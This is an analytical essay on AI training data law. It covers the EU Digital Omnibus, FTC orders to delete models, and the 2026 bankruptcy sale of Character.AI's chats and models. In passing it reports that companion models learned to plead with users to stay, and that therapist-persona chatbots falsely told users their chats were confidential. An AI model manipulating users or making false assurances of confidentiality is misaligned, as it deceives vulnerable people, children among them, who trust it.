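EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it as a simplification. Their text would add an article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, as Cornelißen explains. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then agree on a final text. The camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training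 und Co* (2026).

Supporters argue that companies need clear rules and lower costs. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the package's expected savings for businesses at €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, including changes to cookie banners, so it is weak evidence of the training rule's value. The argument about clarity is stronger, because developers already train on this basis and a written rule may be preferable to a practice that regulators tolerate without clearly approving.

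Critics see the governments' text as a blanket permission. The privacy group noyb, in *AI*, calls it "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes for AI companies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the position weakens data protection while protecting trade secrets. Others object to the process. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of reports by the German site netzpolitik.org, notes that the Commission made its proposal without first carrying out a full impact assessment.

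The governments rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The narrower definition might have let a company treat chat logs as outside the GDPR once it could no longer identify the users itself.

The new article on its own would probably change less for the 12-year-old than either side suggests. It refers to Article 6(1)(f), so a company would presumably still have to weigh its interests against hers and give her age special weight. The Commission's original version explicitly mentioned children and gave everyone an unconditional right to object.

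The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9, which poses a greater danger to her. It would cover sensitive data that remains in AI training sets after a company has tried to keep it out. If the company finds such data and removing it would take disproportionate effort, it could instead keep the data and prevent the model from revealing it. That is practical for a medical detail buried in billions of web pages, but it would be much harder to justify for a companion app, where users' health and sex lives are among the main subjects of conversation and the company can expect to find sensitive data in almost any log.

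## Orders to delete models, and the sale of Character.AI

A **model deletion order** makes a company destroy both the data it collected unlawfully and the model it trained on that data. American lawyers often call this algorithmic disgorgement, because disgorgement means giving up the profits of wrongdoing. Without such orders, a company could unlawfully collect children's conversations, train a model on them, erase the conversations when a regulator noticed, and keep the model.

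### Everalbum and Kurbo

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of telling users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, when most users couldn't turn it off. Everalbum had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public collections to develop face recognition software for business customers. It settled in 2021 and paid no fine, but had to destroy the models it had built with biometric information from the app.

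WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. In 2022, the American government accused the company of breaking COPPA by collecting data from children under 13 without proper notice and parental consent. Hundreds of users had signed up as over 13, later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and kept their access. WW paid $1.5 million. Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that WW also had to destroy specified children's data and any models built with personal information from children under 13 in the Kurbo program.

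Kurbo is the closest precedent for the 12-year-old with the false birth date. But both companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC can force a company to destroy a model.

The FTC relies mainly on companies to report their own compliance. Each company had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and the agency can ask for records and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Neither order appears to have required an outside expert to search the company's servers. Self-reporting may be enough when the model is a single known file, but a chatbot company may have dozens of saved versions and descendant models, and the FTC would depend on the company's training records to find them all.

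### When the unlawful data is a small part of a large model

The Everalbum and Kurbo orders covered models built "in whole or in part" with the data, with no minimum share. Suppose a developer pretrains a chatbot on 10 trillion tokens, and 1 billion of them come from children's chats that the developer had no right to use. An order like Everalbum's would require the developer to delete the whole model because of one ten-thousandth of its training data.

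The argument for deleting a model even when only a small share of its training data was unlawful is deterrence. If a small share were a defence, a company could protect itself by mixing unlawful data into enough lawful data, and the biggest developers would have the least to fear. The argument against is that millions of people would lose a useful product over data that had little effect on it. If deletion is a regulator's only strong remedy, it may also be too drastic for the regulator ever to use. The FTC didn't make Amazon destroy Alexa's speech models in 2023, although no public evidence shows that it held back because deletion seemed too drastic.

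How much a developer loses when it has to delete a model depends largely on when the chats entered training. A small companion company may start with a model that anyone can download and fine-tune it on its users' conversations. If it has to destroy the fine-tuned version, it loses only the fine-tuning and can return to the original model. A developer that used the chats in pretraining may have no earlier version worth going back to.

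**Partial retraining** is the closest substitute for deletion. The company restores the last weights it saved before training on the unlawful chats, then repeats the later training without them. If it leaves out all the unlawful chats, the model also loses the habits it learned from them, such as pleading with users to stay, whereas unlearning one girl's log would leave those habits in place. Partial retraining works only if the company kept the old weights and can show when it trained on each batch of chats. Regulators could encourage better records by reserving full deletion for companies that can't produce them.

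**A fine** is simpler, but the company keeps the model and can treat the fine as the price of the data.

**Limits on use** leave the model in place. A regulator could bar a company from using the model in companion apps, selling it, or training new models on its answers. This may prevent the most likely harm at little expense, but someone has to enforce the limits for as long as the model exists.

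The Hawaii mother wants OpenAI to pay the people whose conversations trained the model. Payment is fairer to them than a fine that goes to the government, but it does little for a girl who wants her messages out of the model, because the company has in effect bought them.

For a large general model, partial retraining and a fine seem more proportionate than deleting the model. Deletion suits a companion app whose model learned much of how it talks from children's chats. Fines and payments work badly against a company that has run out of money, because the affected families and the government must compete with its other creditors.

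### Character.AI files for bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, which lets it keep operating under a court's supervision while it deals with its debts. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wants to sell or license substantially all its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer who gets a model on those terms may not have to answer for how the seller trained it.

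Disney made the opening bid for part of the assets, offering $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property, which it would share with whoever bought the rest. The app, the brand and the users' accounts needed another buyer.

On October 14, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer of the app or its user data would have to meet nine conditions. Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026) lists among them effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists or doctors, and no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to. The training condition would restrict the buyer's future models, but it doesn't clearly cover models that Character.AI had already trained.

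The states use the account figures from Kentucky's complaint: more than 21 million in the United States, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. One person may have several accounts, and some accounts may contain hardly any conversation.

Character.AI has 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spend an average of two hours a day on the app, according to a court filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). Two hours is at least eight times OpenAI's average for teenagers on ChatGPT.

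### The privacy ombudsman

American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal information when a company's privacy policy prohibits the transfer. The court can then appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises it on how the sale would affect customers. Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer.

The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, disagreed. On October 27, it called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. It also quoted a Character.AI chatbot that had described itself to a user as a safe, confidential space. Though not a contract, the chatbot's reply is good evidence of what a user could reasonably have expected, especially a child who had never read the policy.

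At a hearing on October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee named Lucy Thomson on November 18. She must report on privacy problems and propose protections before the company can sell any assets, according to an announcement by North Carolina's attorney general on which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) is based. Her task covers the sale of AI-related assets as well as chats, so she could also examine the models. She advises the judge and can't block the sale.

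### The contract with Smirks and Pangs

On November 5, the company filed a standard contract for bidders. Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that it contained none of the states' nine conditions. Under the contract, state investigations also would not count as a material adverse effect on what the buyer was getting.

Nine days later, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, set up in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for everything outside Disney's license. The LLC offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain debts.

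The two companies signed a contract on November 16. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the terms that matter most to users:

- The court must allow users' chats and account data to move to the buyer without anyone's further consent.
- Character.AI makes promises to the buyer about user consent, age checks and minors, but these promises end when the sale closes.
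- The buyer makes no commitment about privacy or safety after that.
- The court must find that the buyer isn't liable for "any user interactions" before the sale, and must not impose duties on the buyer that it hasn't accepted.

A buyer of a bankrupt business usually wants protection from the seller's old debts, since few people would buy a company facing an unknown number of lawsuits. Freeing the buyer from the seller's privacy promises is harder to justify, because users relied on those promises when they typed their messages. The buyer could take on the promises along with the accounts, so the usual justification, that a buyer running the same app needs the accounts to keep it working, is not a reason to drop the promises.

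In a November 12 letter to the judge, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, argued that users' chats are built into the company's models and that there is precedent for algorithmic disgorgement. The group didn't ask for a particular order, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026). It enclosed a report on a test of five popular Character.AI characters that posed as therapists or psychiatrists. All five assured the tester that the chat was confidential.

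### The objection by 42 attorneys general

The coalition then grew to 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, and filed an objection to the sale. Jones dates the filing to Friday, November 20, while the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) dates it to Monday, November 23. Friday is more likely to be right, because the file name of the copy on the bankruptcy case's website contains the date November 21.

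The attorneys general objected that the buyer could ignore users' requests to delete their chats and could sell the data again without telling anyone. The chats come with internet addresses, other technical data and risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged, so the buyer could pick out the most troubled users without reading any conversations.

The attorneys general also quoted Character.AI's privacy policy, in which the company said it did "not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Whether selling a whole business breaks that promise is disputed. Many privacy policies make an exception for such sales, and Character.AI says its policy permits this one. The attorneys general have a stronger argument about children under 13, because COPPA forbids disclosing their information without verifiable parental consent, and bankruptcy doesn't suspend that law.

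The coalition asked the court to reject the sale terms and to reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder. At a minimum, it wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that the company name its backer, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The US Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Those objections concerned who could open the bidding, so withdrawing them doesn't show that either approved of the privacy terms.

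### The auction and the company's reply

On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Cash made up $24.7 million of the bid, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash comes to a little over a dollar per American account, and the price also covers the app, the brand and the models. Disney won its $20 million license.

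In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep running the platform, and that user information will move with the platform so that people can still reach their accounts, characters and old chats. The company also promises not to transfer the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data.

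This answers part of the states' objection. Adults who are attached to their characters would probably prefer a new owner to losing years of conversation. Leaving out minors' accounts improves on the November terms as the states described them. The cash price also more than doubled from the opening bid to the final one, which suggests that protecting minors' data doesn't have to ruin a sale.

The exclusion depends on how the company decides who is under 18. Data from the 12-year-old who claimed to be 18 would go to the new owner along with the adults' data, unless the company's age checks had identified her as a minor. Data from a 19-year-old who talked to a character about suicide at 16 might also be transferred, because the company's statement refers to under-18 users rather than to chats written by minors. The attorneys general asked for protection of chats that users wrote as minors,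 which would cover the 19-year-old's earlier chats. The company's statement also doesn't specify what will happen to the unsold data. Unless someone deletes it, a bankrupt company will still hold conversations from more than 2 million minors' accounts.

### The models

Character.AI lists its AI models among what Smirks and Pangs will receive. If it trained those models on minors' chats, leaving out the accounts doesn't remove what the models learned from those chats.

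In its training documentation, Jones reports, Character.AI confirms that it trains its models on users' interactions and acknowledges that the data it processes and filters may contain personal information. BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* describes a June 2026 policy under which training is on by default, only users in Britain and the European Economic Area can opt out, and the opt-out covers only new content. According to the website terms.law's reading of the company's policies, data from 13- to 17-year-olds is treated the same way as adults' data unless a regional law adds protection.

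BAA Atlas and terms.law offer outside readings of Character.AI's policies, so they are weaker evidence than the policies themselves. Together with the company's own documentation, they make it likely that Character.AI trained on some teenagers' chats, since teenagers could chat freely on the app until November 2025. But these sources don't establish which chats went into which model, or whether a filter removed the most sensitive ones. Jones points out that nobody has publicly established whether the company trained on the chats of Megan Garcia's son. Her lawsuit won't answer this, because the court dismissed it in October 2026 after the settlement.

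According to the states' filings, Character.AI told the proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents and policies applied. If those records are as good as the company suggested, the ombudsman could use them to identify which models were trained on minors' chats. Few outsiders have ever been able to do this for a commercial chatbot.

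In their November objection, the states asked the court to exclude certain categories of sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale, citing the FTC's model deletion cases. This is a milder remedy than destroying the models, because the bankrupt company would keep them and could offer them to someone else unless the court forbade that. The Disney license complicates this further, because Giella describes it as covering Character.AI's AI technology. The states objected to that license separately.

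Jones wants the judge to pause the sale until the court knows how the company built the models. But a bankrupt company's assets lose value while it looks for a buyer, and creditors bear the loss. No court has found that Character.AI trained on anyone's data unlawfully, whereas the Everalbum and Kurbo orders settled specific accusations by the government. A bankruptcy judge deciding on a sale within a few weeks would also have difficulty holding the equivalent of a trial on COPPA.

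The judge could let the sale go ahead but require the buyer to replace any model trained on minors' chats within a fixed time, rather than ordering the models destroyed. Replacing them would be fairly cheap if Character.AI fine-tuned them from models that anyone can download. The sale order could also require the company to test its models for memorized text before the sale closes, while it still has the minors' chats. After the sale, Smirks and Pangs would have the models but not the chats needed to check them. If the old company then erased the chats, nobody could run the test properly.

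The protection from past claims matters as much as the models. Suppose Kentucky proves in 2028 that Character.AI trained on children's chats without consent. The old company would have no model left to destroy, and Smirks and Pangs could argue that the sale order protects it from claims about conversations before the sale. A sentence in the order preserving regulators' power over the models would prevent that argument, but the November contract lets the buyer walk away from duties it hasn't accepted. The court has not yet approved the sale and has scheduled the hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026.
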